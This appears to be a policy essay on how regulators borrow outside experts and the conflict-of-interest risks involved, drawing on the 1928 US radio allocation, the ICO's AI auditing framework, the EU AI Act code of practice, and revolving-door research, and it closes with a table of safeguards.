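At a hearing on 23 April, three trade associations, for broadcasters, radio dealers and manufacturers, asked for as little change as the law allowed. The engineers' plan had room for at most 340 stations, about half the number then on the air, according to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a history of the episode. Members of the broadcasters' association thought the plan too theoretical. Dellinger then wrote the commission a memorandum on the hearing's proposals, although he had just chaired the conference that endorsed a rival plan.

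Listeners had a smaller part in this. Commissioner Harold Lafount had travelled 8,206 miles around the western states that winter to study reception and programmes, interviewing 769 people from radio stations and 141 listeners.

The commission also wanted fewer stations. In May it ordered 164 of them to show that they served the public interest, and spent two weeks in July hearing their cases. On 23 July, after the stations had finished, it heard engineering evidence about how many stations the country could accommodate, and it applied that evidence to every case. The witnesses included Dellinger, Hogan and Jansky, who had all been advising the commission. Sixty-two stations lost or gave up their licences, over half of them by default.

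Commissioners Orestes Caldwell, Sam Pickard and Lafount worked on the new allocation with the engineering staff in July and August. The Federal Radio Commission reported that several plans, "complete in every detail", failed to win a majority. On 30 August four of the five commissioners approved General Order 40, which gave 40 channels to powerful stations, eight for each zone, and left the other 50 for stations to share. Robinson voted against it because he still thought the law called for gradual change and considered the power limits for some stations too high.

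The commissioners settled the wording of the order only after a majority had agreed how it would apply to existing stations, so when they adopted the general rule, they already knew which stations would benefit. With hundreds of stations already on the air, this may have been the only practical way to reach agreement. But it makes the allocation harder to defend as the neutral result of an engineering principle.

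The Department of Commerce printed the order the next day in the Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928). Dellinger explained the engineering in a memorandum on 4 September, and three days later he issued a supporting analysis by Hogan, who congratulated the commissioners on their work. Hogan was a respected consultant, but he had advised the commission and testified for it, so his approval was not an independent check.

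### Capture or engineering?

The two national networks, NBC and CBS, grew quickly after the order. In 1927 they had 44 affiliates, or 6.4% of all stations. Within four years they had 30%, and counting broadcasting hours and power, they accounted for nearly 70% of American broadcasting, according to McChesney. All but three of the 40 powerful stations belonged to a network or were affiliated with one. College stations fell from about 100 in 1927 to fewer than half that in 1930, and by 1934 non-profit stations of all kinds had 2% of broadcasting time.

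McChesney argues that the order was made for commercial broadcasters. In his account, three commissioners with close ties to the industry worked out the plan in unpublicised meetings with broadcasters and with engineers who often worked for them. There is good evidence of ties to the industry. Alfred Goldsmith was president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, whose committee backed the plan, and was also chief broadcast engineer of RCA. RCA led a group of allied companies that critics called the radio trust. An engineer from Westinghouse, another member of the group, sat on the committee.

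McChesney goes too far when he writes that the order had almost no public or congressional input. The commission heard from the industry at a well-attended meeting in April, and Davis sent it a letter about how to apply his own amendment. His criticism applies better to the later drafting sessions, where the commissioners made their final bargains.

The growth of the networks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because NBC and CBS were new in 1927 and would probably have expanded under any allocation that let them. The Federal Radio Commission denied favouring network stations, and pointed out that many had joined a network only after they received a good frequency. Non-profit stations had also been closing before the order. McChesney counts well over 200 of them in 1925. The order probably sped up their decline, because a college that had to share a channel with a commercial station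 often received fewer hours.

The historian Hugh Slotten contends instead that engineers' views came to dominate because important commissioners hoped a technical solution would spare them a bitter political argument. In his account, the engineers understood the public interest as the best service the technology could provide. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* finds this attractive but only partly convincing, because the commission used much more detailed engineering data in 1930 and 1931 than it had in 1928. That objection misses part of Slotten's point, since commissioners could have used even a rough engineering plan in 1928 to avoid the political argument.

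Some of the strongest evidence that the plan favoured large companies comes from inside the commission. In a memorandum of 17 August 1928, quoted in *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, Louis Caldwell told the commissioners that the "so-called trust stations receive the very best treatment" while big independent stations in the Middle West had to share time. He also thought that the plan fell far short of equality in the number of stations. This was brave advice from a temporary lawyer, but he was also arguing for former clients if the stations he had represented in April were independents. The commission did not say which stations they were.

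It is also unclear who would have captured the commission. RCA's interests differed from those of small broadcasters, and the trade associations opposed the engineers' plan. ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, rejects the economist Ronald Coase's view that broadcasters had captured radio regulation, on the grounds that every major interest with money in radio wanted regulation, including the makers of radio sets. This broad support helps explain why Congress regulated radio at all, but it explains less about who received the best channels. RCA also had a stake in both broadcasting and set making, since it held patents that set makers needed.

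There is solid evidence of industry access and benefit in General Order 40, but little evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. Slotten is right that interference gave the commission a reason to clear some channels, but the engineers could not say on technical grounds alone how many. They had offered 50 and 30, and the commission chose 40. The power limit was just as open. The majority settled on 25 kilowatts, with trials of 50, while Robinson wanted 10. These were choices about how much of the band large stations should have. Engineers employed in the industry had helped to set the range, and the commissioners chose within it.

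### The Information Commissioner's AI fellow

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was already an established regulator when it began to work on AI in the late 2010s. It had lawyers, investigators and a technology department but no method for auditing AI systems, so it hired an academic to help write one.

Reuben Binns was a researcher who had joined the University of Oxford in 2015. FutureScot's *ICO appoints researcher to develop method for auditing algorithms* reported that the ICO appointed him as its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI, on a fixed two-year term, to investigate a framework for auditing algorithms. In the ICO's *A call for participation*, the commissioner wrote of "recruiting" him, which suggests a fixed-term appointment rather than a secondment. But Oxford Faculty of Law's *The ICO's AI auditing framework* listed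 him as a postdoctoral researcher at the university when he gave a talk there about the work.

European data protection law already allowed people, in some circumstances, to object to profiling or challenge a decision made solely by a machine. It also required organisations to identify risks in advance through a data protection impact assessment. But it did not explain how an auditor should check compliance in a system that had learned its rules from data, and Binns was there to fill that technical gap.

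Binns led a team from the ICO's own Technology Policy and Innovation Directorate, so permanent staff worked on the framework from the start and could learn why he preferred one test to another while he was still at the ICO. The ICO also asked outsiders to take part before it had a full draft of the framework.

In February 2020 the ICO published its draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* for consultation. The draft set out what the ICO meant by AI, who the guidance was for, which laws applied and why the regulator had chosen a risk-based approach. An official has to take responsibility for choices like these, because they determine which organisations will read the guidance and what those organisations will think it requires.

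The ICO got a second technical opinion through consultation. Kazim and Koshiyama went through the draft section by section in *A Review of the UK-ICO’s Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*. They welcomed its mix of technical matters, such as assessing a system's effects, and non-technical ones, such as human oversight. A regulator with one AI specialist particularly needs such reviews because few of its own staff can correct him.

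Binns, now an associate professor at Oxford, held his fellowship from 2018 to 2020, according to Oxford Martin School's *Dr Reuben Binns*. The consultation therefore opened in his last year. Two years was enough to produce a full draft, but it left little time to revise the guidance after organisations had tried to use it.

### Outside drafters for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 56 provides for a code of practice detailing how companies can meet those duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, arranged for outside experts to write the code.

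These experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, were outside drafters. The AI Office selected and appointed them, as the European Commission explains, but did not borrow them from an employer to work on its staff. An institution has less control over outside drafters than over secondees, because it cannot direct their drafting day by day.

In July 2024 the European AI Office invited others to take part through its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which was open to model providers, companies that build products on their models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, rightsholder organisations, academics and other independent experts.

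Choosing the chairs was difficult. The AI Office had to find people who understood a young and disputed field, vet and weigh their interests, and balance countries and genders, according to an August 2024 Euronews article. Many of the leading experts on AI safety lived outside the EU. The Commission later described the chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts. A regulator that copies the model needs to define "independent" in its conflict-of-interest rules, for instance by stating whether a chair may hold shares in a developer and how long ago any paid work for one must have ended.

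The chairs and vice-chairs wrote successive drafts, and participants discussed them in the working groups over three rounds. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs presented the text in their own names and asked for written comments by 30 March. They also published answers to common questions and an explanation of parts of the code.

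About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and in separate workshops for model providers, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The workshops gave the companies that the code would govern a second way to reach its drafters. The drafters needed the providers' knowledge of how they tested their models and what each commitment would involve. But a company could also use the workshops to argue for a weaker commitment without its critics in the room. A regulator can partly address this objection by publishing what providers asked for and which changes followed.

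The process was also under political pressure. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025) reports that conflicting interests overshadowed the debate, and that the third draft, expected in mid-February 2025, was at least a month late because the chairs had concerns about it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies complained that EU digital rules were too burdensome and pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, which it refused to do at the time.

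The code was due in May 2025, but the AI Office published it on 10 July. It had chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to assess the code and could approve it through an adequacy decision. The law firm expected the Commission to follow with an implementing act.

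The European Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was adequate. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by another method. The Commission promised that, until it began to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

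Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the text was published. The institutions could in principle have rejected it, but companies would then have faced new duties without the document that explained how to meet them. Officials follow the long drafting process and may have raised their objections earlier, but the late delivery still made rejecting the text much more disruptive.

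The Commission itself wrote separate guidelines on the main concepts, including which companies count as providers of general-purpose models. The outside experts could therefore write what providers should do without also having to define the term.

### Who wrote, who decided and what lasted

| | Federal Radio Commission | ICO | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | Three commissioners, with borrowed and temporary engineers | A fixed-term fellow and a team of ICO staff | Outside chairs and vice-chairs |
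| Who held the decision | Five commissioners, who voted 4–1 | The ICO | The Commission and the AI Board |
| What was left when the experts went | The powerful single-station channels; a quota method that lasted until 1930 | Draft guidance and staff who had worked on it | The code, the drafters' published explanations and a task force that the AI Office chairs |

The regulator or its parent institution kept the formal power to decide in each case, but had more room to use that power in some cases than in others. The radio commissioners turned down several complete plans before they accepted one. The ICO could change its guidance at any stage, because its own staff were helping to write it. The AI Office and the Board received a finished text close to a legal deadline, from people they did not manage.

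Of the three, the ICO's arrangement gave permanent staff the best chance of understanding the work after the expert left. But it required a directorate for him to lead, which a new regulator may not have. The radio commission was closer to a new regulator's situation. Dellinger and Hogan each filled more than one of the roles of adviser, witness and reviewer, and the commission's experience suggests keeping those roles separate even when experts are scarce.

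The EU arrangement made it unusually clear who wrote the code. Its weakness is that the AI Office has to apply and update commitments that other people worded. The European Commission says that the chairs and vice-chairs tried to make the code future-proof but accepts that AI is changing quickly. The AI Office can settle questions of meaning in the task force that signatories set up to help apply the code consistently. Because the task force consists of the companies that signed, officials will need their own record of what the drafters intended.

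The experts' jobs at the radio commission changed hands quickly. Dellinger was already a former chief engineer when he described the work in *Engineering Aspects of the Work of the Federal Radio Commission* (1929), a year after his appointment. Webster, the lawyer who had been on loan from the Department of Justice, later became general counsel and resigned in December 1929. The law that made the commission permanent created the office of chief engineer, and the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1930) records that it went to C. B. Jolliffe, another official from the Bureau of Standards.

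The new staff could change how the commission counted, and in June 1930 the commission replaced its 1928 quota method with a system of units that took account of a station's power, hours and type of channel. The division of the band itself was much harder to reopen. Educators, trade unions and religious broadcasters campaigned for years to have part of it reserved for non-profit stations. In May 1934 an amendment to give such stations 25% of the channels failed by 42 votes to 23.

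## How borrowed staff can tilt a regulator towards their employers

Louis Caldwell served briefly as the radio commission's general counsel, then returned to private practice with a detailed knowledge of how the commission had divided the broadcast band. That is not necessarily improper, but experts who expect to return to an employer can favour that employer in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

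### Four channels of influence

A secondee from a company may keep its shares, or qualify for its bonus, while working at the regulator. She can then gain or lose money when a rule she drafts changes what the company earns. Suppose a seconded engineer holds £200,000 of shares in her employer. A reporting duty that lowers the company's value by 0.1% costs her £200, which would sway few people, but a decision that delays its main product and lowers its value by 5% costs her £10,000. The financial tie therefore matters most for the few decisions that affect a whole business.

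A secondee who expects to return to her employer can favour it even if she owns none of its shares. Its managers will choose her next post and decide whether to promote her, and she can guess what they would like without anyone telling her. She may leave the strictest option out of a paper, or drop an argument that she would have pressed if her job were secure.

Secondees can tilt a regulator without acting out of self-interest if they write the assumptions of their trade into a draft as common sense. This effect of a shared professional outlook is called intellectual capture. ProMarket describes how it could happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. SEC lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, many of whom dislike private lawsuits by groups of investors. They have little direct contact with the lawyers who bring those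 suits, so they mostly hear one side's view. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) found the research inconclusive on the usual worry, which is about SEC staff who leave for industry. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they were concerned that the heads of the SEC's divisions may expose it to cultural bias.

A secondee's inside knowledge can benefit her employer after the secondment ends, even if every draft she wrote for the regulator was fair. During the secondment, she learns why the regulator chose each definition, which options it rejected and where it expects to look for breaches. When she returns, she can use this knowledge to help her employer comply with the rules or find gaps in them. If her employer is a law firm or consultancy, it can also sell the knowledge to clients.

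Each channel would leave different signs, though most of the signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Channel | What an observer would see if it were operating | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial tie | Secondees with shares or a bonus at stake propose gentler options than colleagues from the same company who have neither, especially on expensive questions | Senior people hold more shares and may know more about costs |
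| Expected return | A secondee treats her own employer more gently than its competitors, and becomes milder as the loan runs out | She knows her employer's systems best, so she sees more reasons for exceptions |
| Shared outlook | Drafts suit the whole industry, even when the drafter has nothing to gain, and overlook harms that companies do not record | The industry may be right |
| Inside knowledge | The lender finds gaps in the rules sooner than its rivals do, or advertises the secondment to clients | The lender may have better lawyers |

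A strict draft of the rules can still reflect the influence of the secondees' employers. Pagliari points out that capture can also produce tougher rules, if they help the leading firms to keep out competitors. A company with a hundred compliance staff can meet an audit requirement that would put a start-up out of business. An observer therefore has to ask whom a draft helps, not just how strict it looks.

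### The accountancy firms at the Treasury

A British parliamentary inquiry in 2013 centred on inside knowledge. On 31 January the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts questioned the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, about tax avoidance. The firms employed nearly 9,000 people on tax work in Britain and earned £2 billion a year from it, according to UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013). They had 250 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same multinational charge one another, while the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had 65.

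The firms also lent staff to the Treasury to advise on the technical side of new tax laws. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, told the hearing that a KPMG employee had been "lead policy adviser" on secondment to the Treasury, advising on tax and innovation. His work included the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate. He had since returned to KPMG and joined a team that did patent box work. Hodge called this "shocking" and compared it to a poacher who becomes a gamekeeper and then returns to poaching, according to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*.

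In its report that April, the committee cited KPMG brochures that presented the patent box as a business opportunity to reduce UK tax, as New Statesman (2013) reported. RegFollower, a tax news service, described marketing in which a firm mentioned that its staff had advised the government on the patent box and on the controlled foreign company rules, which let a country tax some of the profits its companies keep in subsidiaries abroad. The committee said the firms appeared to use inside knowledge of legislation to sell advice on paying less tax. Hodge called this a "ridiculous conflict of interest" and wanted a code of conduct for tax advisers to ban it.

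The firms replied that their people supplied expertise and left the decisions to others. Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, said secondees did not write legislation or make policy. Bill Dodwell of Deloitte said his firm's secondees had all reported to experienced officials and had never driven a policy. PwC's Kevin Nicholson said the firm gave technical advice only when the government asked for it. HMRC's director-general of business tax, Jim Harra, supported the firms, saying that there were very few secondees and that senior officials closely directed their work, according to Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*. The committee was ready to believe that secondees gave only technical advice, but did not find this reassuring, because most members of Parliament are not tax experts and depend on people who are.

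In a statement after the hearing, McCormick said that secondees came back with a very good grasp of what Parliament had intended and a strong understanding of how the rules would be applied, which left KPMG well placed to help its clients comply. Harra also accepted that secondees "do go back out with some expertise". The firms and the committee agreed that secondees brought knowledge back to their firms and that clients benefited, but they disagreed about whether clients used it against the purpose of the law.

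The committee's case on that question was weak. A patent box exists to lower a company's tax bill, so a brochure promoting it as a way to pay less tax is not evidence of abuse. The scheme took effect only in April 2013, so nobody could have shown in January how clients were using it. To make its case, the committee would have needed to find companies claiming relief for something Parliament had not meant to reward, or wording that the secondee had left loose in a way that helped clients. The committee's summary was more cautious than Hodge's spoken remarks, referring to what "look like cases" of advisers changing sides.

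Its complaint about unequal access was stronger. The firms accepted that secondments might make them appear able to influence legislation in favour of their larger clients. Dodwell answered that professional bodies, which his firm supports, work hard to ensure that officials also hear from smaller businesses. But a secondee in the Treasury has better access than a professional body that sends in a submission, because the secondee hears why officials accepted one argument and rejected another.

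The UK Government refused to have a code of conduct set out how advisers should handle such conflicts, although it agreed that safeguards were needed and said it already had some. Others thought the committee had exaggerated the problem. Taxation's *Big four seconded eight staff in 2012-2014* (2015) reported that Deloitte and PwC had each supplied three people to work for senior policy advisers at the Treasury over that period, and KPMG and Ernst & Young one each. The magazine thought the small numbers cast doubt on the claim of undue influence. The firms do not seem to have filled the Treasury with their staff, but the patent box dispute concerned one person, and a headcount is a poor measure of influence if that person is the lead adviser on the rule in question.

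The Office of Tax Simplification, a Treasury unit that looked for ways to make tax law less complicated, was the smallest of these bodies and in some ways the closest to a new regulator. It had fewer than six full-time staff. Deloitte had lent it someone for free, and the office had asked for another. Asked whether PwC would send someone senior, Nicholson said that he would, "as long as I wasn't then criticised for having someone on the inside". An office that small has few permanent staff to check what a senior adviser from a large firm proposes.

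The Treasury is a ministry, not a regulator. Ministers decide tax policy and Parliament votes on the law, so several people can change a secondee's wording before it becomes law. A regulator often makes binding rules under powers Parliament has already granted, and fewer outsiders may read a reporting form than a Finance Bill. A secondee with the same skills and employer could therefore have more influence at a regulator. However, HMRC could watch how accountants used the tax rules after they took effect, and a regulator with inspection powers can do the same with its own rules.

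Established regulators borrow from these firms too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, took in 25 people from the four firms in 2014 and sent five the other way, according to Insurance Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants*. That one-year intake was about three times the eight secondees at the Treasury between 2012 and 2014. The FCA denied that the loans created a conflict of interest and said every secondee had to sign a code of conduct and a confidentiality agreement, according to Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* (2015). Such agreements can stop a secondee from passing on documents, but she still returns to her employer knowing how the regulator thinks.

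### Consultants at The Pensions Regulator

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes in Britain, opened in April 2005 and has run a secondment programme since that year. In one early loan, the merchant bank Close Brothers sent Darren Redmayne for several months. Professional Pensions' *Redmayne seconded to TPR as adviser* reported that he would work mainly on the new rules for funding pension schemes and help assess recovery plans, in which employers and trustees set out how they will close a scheme's deficit. He was also to advise on how the regulator's decisions affect companies. The regulator was asking someone who knew companies well to explain how they would react to its new rules.

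The Pensions Regulator advertises the knowledge that secondees take back to their employers. In its *Secondment Testimonials*, Jacqui Reid, a seconded lawyer, describes using her industry experience to shape the policy team's thinking. She returned to her firm with "the inside track on why The Pensions Regulator operates in the way it does". Jamie MacKenzie, a business analyst, took a leading role in negotiations and advised on strategy for investigations into how schemes had valued their funding. When he later advised companies and trustees, he found it "invaluable" to be able to see things from the regulator's point of view. Gareth Mackinder, an actuary who handled recovery plans for a year, writes that his employer came to understand how the regulator was likely to interpret trustees' decisions.

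Hodge had treated this kind of knowledge as a scandal in the Treasury's case, but here it is the benefit that persuades firms to lend staff. The regulator gets an actuary who can take on cases almost at once, and the firm gets a better-informed adviser back. Nothing in the testimonials suggests that anyone misused information or went easy on a client, though they are recruitment material and would be unlikely to mention a bad experience. They do clearly show how a firm can gain from lending staff even when the secondment is honest.

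Many people in the pensions business thought the conflict was milder than in tax. Professional Pensions' *Buzz* reported that about a third of contributors to a reader poll worried about conflicts of interest, but most thought the benefits outweighed the risks. One contributor argued that the regulator did nothing that pension specialists wanted to "game" for their clients, so secondees had nothing to manipulate.

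The argument is sound for some clients. Tax advisers' clients usually want to pay the state less, so they gain directly from a gap in the law. The trustees of a pension scheme want enough money to pay its members, which is also what the regulator wants. But an employer that has to fill a deficit in the scheme may want to pay more slowly, and both MacKenzie and Mackinder had advised companies as well as trustees. The Pensions Regulator does not assume that interests coincide. Its *Code of conduct* gives an example of a secondee with a conflict of interest because the firm that lent them has a client under investigation by the regulator.

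One sceptic in the poll objected separately that consultants would shape the regulator's work to benefit consultants. Another contributor complained about the reviews of employers' finances that the regulator told trustees to commission from accountancy firms. A consultancy can gain from a rule its clients dislike if they have to hire a consultant to comply. The usual test for capture, whether a rule is too gentle on the industry, would miss this. An official reviewing a consultant's draft would do better to ask who will be paid to carry out each requirement.

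The regulator has also borrowed staff from organisations that do not sell such advice. Phillips reported in *TPR drafts in FCA and PRA staff for help* that when the regulator began to authorise master trusts, which are pension schemes that serve many unrelated employers, it brought in experienced staff from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking and insurance supervisor. These staff already knew how to authorise firms, which was more useful for the new regime than detailed knowledge of any one pension provider, and their employers had no clients to favour.

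### How a later job can make officials stricter or more lenient

None of these cases measures whether secondees change a regulator's decisions. Most of the quantitative research concerns the revolving door, where officials resign and find new jobs. Economists have two opposing theories about how the hope of such a job affects an official's work.

If future employers want expertise, an official has a reason to be strict, which researchers call the "human capital" hypothesis. Winning hard cases demonstrates skill, and companies facing complicated rules will pay for someone who has mastered them. If future employers want influence, the official has a reason to be lenient, either as a favour to a future boss or because making friends helps their career more than working on cases. This is the "rent-seeking" hypothesis. Which hypothesis holds can differ between agencies and even between two lawyers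 in the same office.

The SEC is a good place to test them, because court records show which of its lawyers worked on each case. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007 (published in the Journal of Accounting and Economics as *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, 2015). When data collection ended in 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 103 (31%) had joined private law firms and 37 had gone to other employers.

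Since 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, the researchers could not judge the lawyers' toughness by how often they won. They instead looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms collected more in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

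The researchers found a sharper pattern when they looked at which firms the lawyers joined. Lawyers who went on to firms that often defended clients against the SEC had, on average, achieved tougher results while at the SEC. The researchers scored each firm by the number of cases in their sample in which it had defended clients against the SEC, so Latham & Watkins, with six cases, scored six. A one-point higher score for a lawyer's future employer, equivalent to moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile, was associated with 28% more in damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

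Talent could explain part of this, if the best lawyers both win more and get better offers. The researchers controlled for years at the SEC and for an Ivy League law degree, which are rough measures of ability. They also argued that if talent were the whole explanation, good lawyers who left for other employers should have been tough too, but they found tougher results only among those who went to specialist firms. They did find some signs of leniency where contacts are likely to be worth more. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked near senior officials in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

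The study leaves out the stage at which a favour would be easiest to hide. The SEC does not disclose whom it investigated and decided not to charge, so a case that a lawyer quietly dropped would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. deHaan and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to rule-making, which matters most in a new regulator's first months.

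Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an inventor gets a patent and how much it protects, and some later work for the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) compared how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. Their data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, according to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, a blog post by the law firm Boult, and about 1,000 of the examiners had left to join law firms.

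Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, which is hard to explain if some examiners are just generous by temperament. The patents also made broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality. If examiners had favoured these firms for filing better applications, one would expect more citations.

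The two results are compatible, because the same official could be strict with most companies and soft on one. The SEC study mostly measures how tough a lawyer was overall, while the patent study measures favour towards particular firms. Visibility may also matter. An SEC lawyer argues in open court, where the opposing firm can see how well they perform, but patent grants are so numerous that outsiders are unlikely to notice a generous one. Choosing a threshold for a reporting form looks more like a patent examiner's work than a trial lawyer's.

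David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied US bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used a large set of public CVs to trace moves between banks and the federal and state agencies that supervise them, and compared those moves with the number of enforcement actions. More regulators left for the private sector during economic booms and when enforcement was intense. If regulators were simply trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left when enforcement was intense. The authors favour a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire people who understand complicated rules. This gives officials a reason to make the rules complicated, a motive similar to the one the sceptic in the pensions poll suspected consultants of having. The study tracks careers and totals of enforcement actions, so it cannot show whether a particular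 regulator went easy on a particular bank.

### Experts seconded to the European Commission

The research closest to the subject is *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008). Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former national experts seconded to the European Commission to find out whose view such experts take when they make decisions.

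The experts said they acted partly for the department where they worked, partly as specialists in their field and partly for the Commission as a whole. The paper attributes this mainly to how their work was organised, since people tend to adopt the concerns of the unit where they work and whose managers give them their tasks. A lasting change of outlook played a smaller part, and most of the Commission's influence wore off when the experts went home.

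If daily work shapes loyalty, a new regulator can win much of its secondees' loyalty during the drafting by giving them a full-time desk, a permanent manager and a clear task. A secondee who spends two days a week at the regulator and three at her company would be less likely to shift her loyalty. But once any secondee returns to her employer, her loyalty would shift back as she works there. She would still know how the regulator works but no longer see its problems from the inside.

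The study relies on what experts said about themselves, and few people would tell a researcher that they had served their employer's interests while on secondment. The employers were also mostly public administrations. A national ministry may want influence in Brussels, but it does not pay its officials in shares or sell advice on the rules they draft. It is unclear whether an engineer from a regulated company would settle into a host organisation as readily.

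### What carries over to secondees

The reassuring part of the SEC evidence depends on a job market in which many firms might reward toughness. A secondee already has an employer, so she has that incentive to be tough only if she plans to leave, or if her employer values skill in dealing with the regulator more than it resents a strict rule. A law firm might well value the skill more, but a company that has to comply with the rule probably would not.

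The patent evidence applies more readily to secondees, because it concerns favour towards identifiable firms. Examiners had to guess who might hire them, and their leniency spread across the likely candidates. A secondee already knows her employer, so any favour could be concentrated on one company. This favour is also easier to look for, because the regulator knows from the first day which company lent each secondee, whereas it cannot know which firm an official will later join. It can compare a secondee's work on her employer with her work on its rivals. That comparison is possible for individual cases but much harder for a general rule, which applies to all the companies.

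Secondees may be more prone to bias than permanent officials because they leave sooner. deHaan and colleagues cite a study of credit rating analysts who left to join companies they had rated. These analysts tended to be tough on their future employers, except in their last year before leaving. A secondee on a one-year loan is in that last year for the whole posting, while a permanent official might spend only one year in twenty in it.

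Evidence about people who came from industry is mixed. Two early studies of the Federal Communications Commission found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry, though their party politics might explain this. In a set of 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. This slightly eases the concern that recruits keep their former employers' outlook. It is weaker evidence about whether secondees favour employers they expect to return to, because those lawyers had resigned from their firms and no one was holding a job for them.

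People who change jobs also make that decision themselves, whereas an employer often has a say in which of its staff go on secondment. A company could send its most capable engineer, the one it can most easily spare, or the one who argues its case best. None of the revolving-door studies covers this choice. A regulator that accepts whomever the lender offers may let the lender influence the draft through that choice, before any writing begins.

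## Rules that limit conflicts of interest, and where they fail

A regulator can refuse the person an employer offers to second, or ask for three names and choose one. After the secondee arrives, the regulator relies on rules about what she may own, work on and decide, and what she may do after the secondment. Each rule limits only some of the four channels of influence (a financial tie, the expectation of returning to her employer, a shared outlook and inside knowledge). Each also leaves the regulator with fewer recruits, fewer working hours or both.

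| Safeguard | Channel it acts on | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of shares, clients and past work | Financial tie and expected return, if someone acts on the form | Everything, if nobody does | A few hours, and candidates who dislike the scrutiny |
| Recusal (standing aside from a matter) | Financial tie and expected return | Shared outlook in the work that remains | Lost work, sometimes most of it |
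| Limits on shareholdings | Financial tie | Expected return | Recruits who would have to sell or forfeit shares |
| No power of decision | The first three, if an official can judge the draft | Options the drafter left out | Time of permanent staff |
| Mixed teams | Shared outlook, and favours to one employer | Interests that all the lenders share | More people to find, and slower drafting |
| Confidentiality after return | Inside knowledge held in documents | What the secondee remembers | Little, though some lenders may gain less from the loan |
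| Cooling-off period | Inside knowledge while it is fresh | Knowledge that stays useful for years | Lenders who cannot use their own employee fully |
| Bar on return | Expected return | Shares and shared outlook | Most secondees, since the loan becomes a resignation |

Disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules, and several of the others depend on it. A regulator cannot ask a professor to step back from a developer's case if it does not know that she advises the developer. Someone also has to read her disclosure form, compare it with her tasks, and check it again when those tasks change.

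Limits on shareholdings work for shares that a secondee can sell. She can't sell unvested shares, so she must either keep or forfeit them. A 2026 Justice Department opinion generally allowed Tech Force recruits to keep theirs. A regulator that doesn't require forfeiture needs to recuse the secondee from decisions that could affect the shares' value.

Mixing people from different backgrounds is the main protection against a shared outlook. Two engineers from rival developers will probably each notice a clause that favours the other's company, but both may overlook a harm that neither company records. The team therefore also needs someone from outside the industry, such as an inspector from another regulator. A small regulator may struggle to find enough people for such a team.

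The rules that apply after a secondment ends are the hardest to enforce, because secondees will remember how officials reasoned, whatever they agreed to. A cooling-off period, during which a former official may not take certain jobs or make certain contacts, works badly for secondees because their home employer is holding a job open for them. The regulator can still ask the employer to keep a returning secondee out of its dealings with the regulator for, say, six months.

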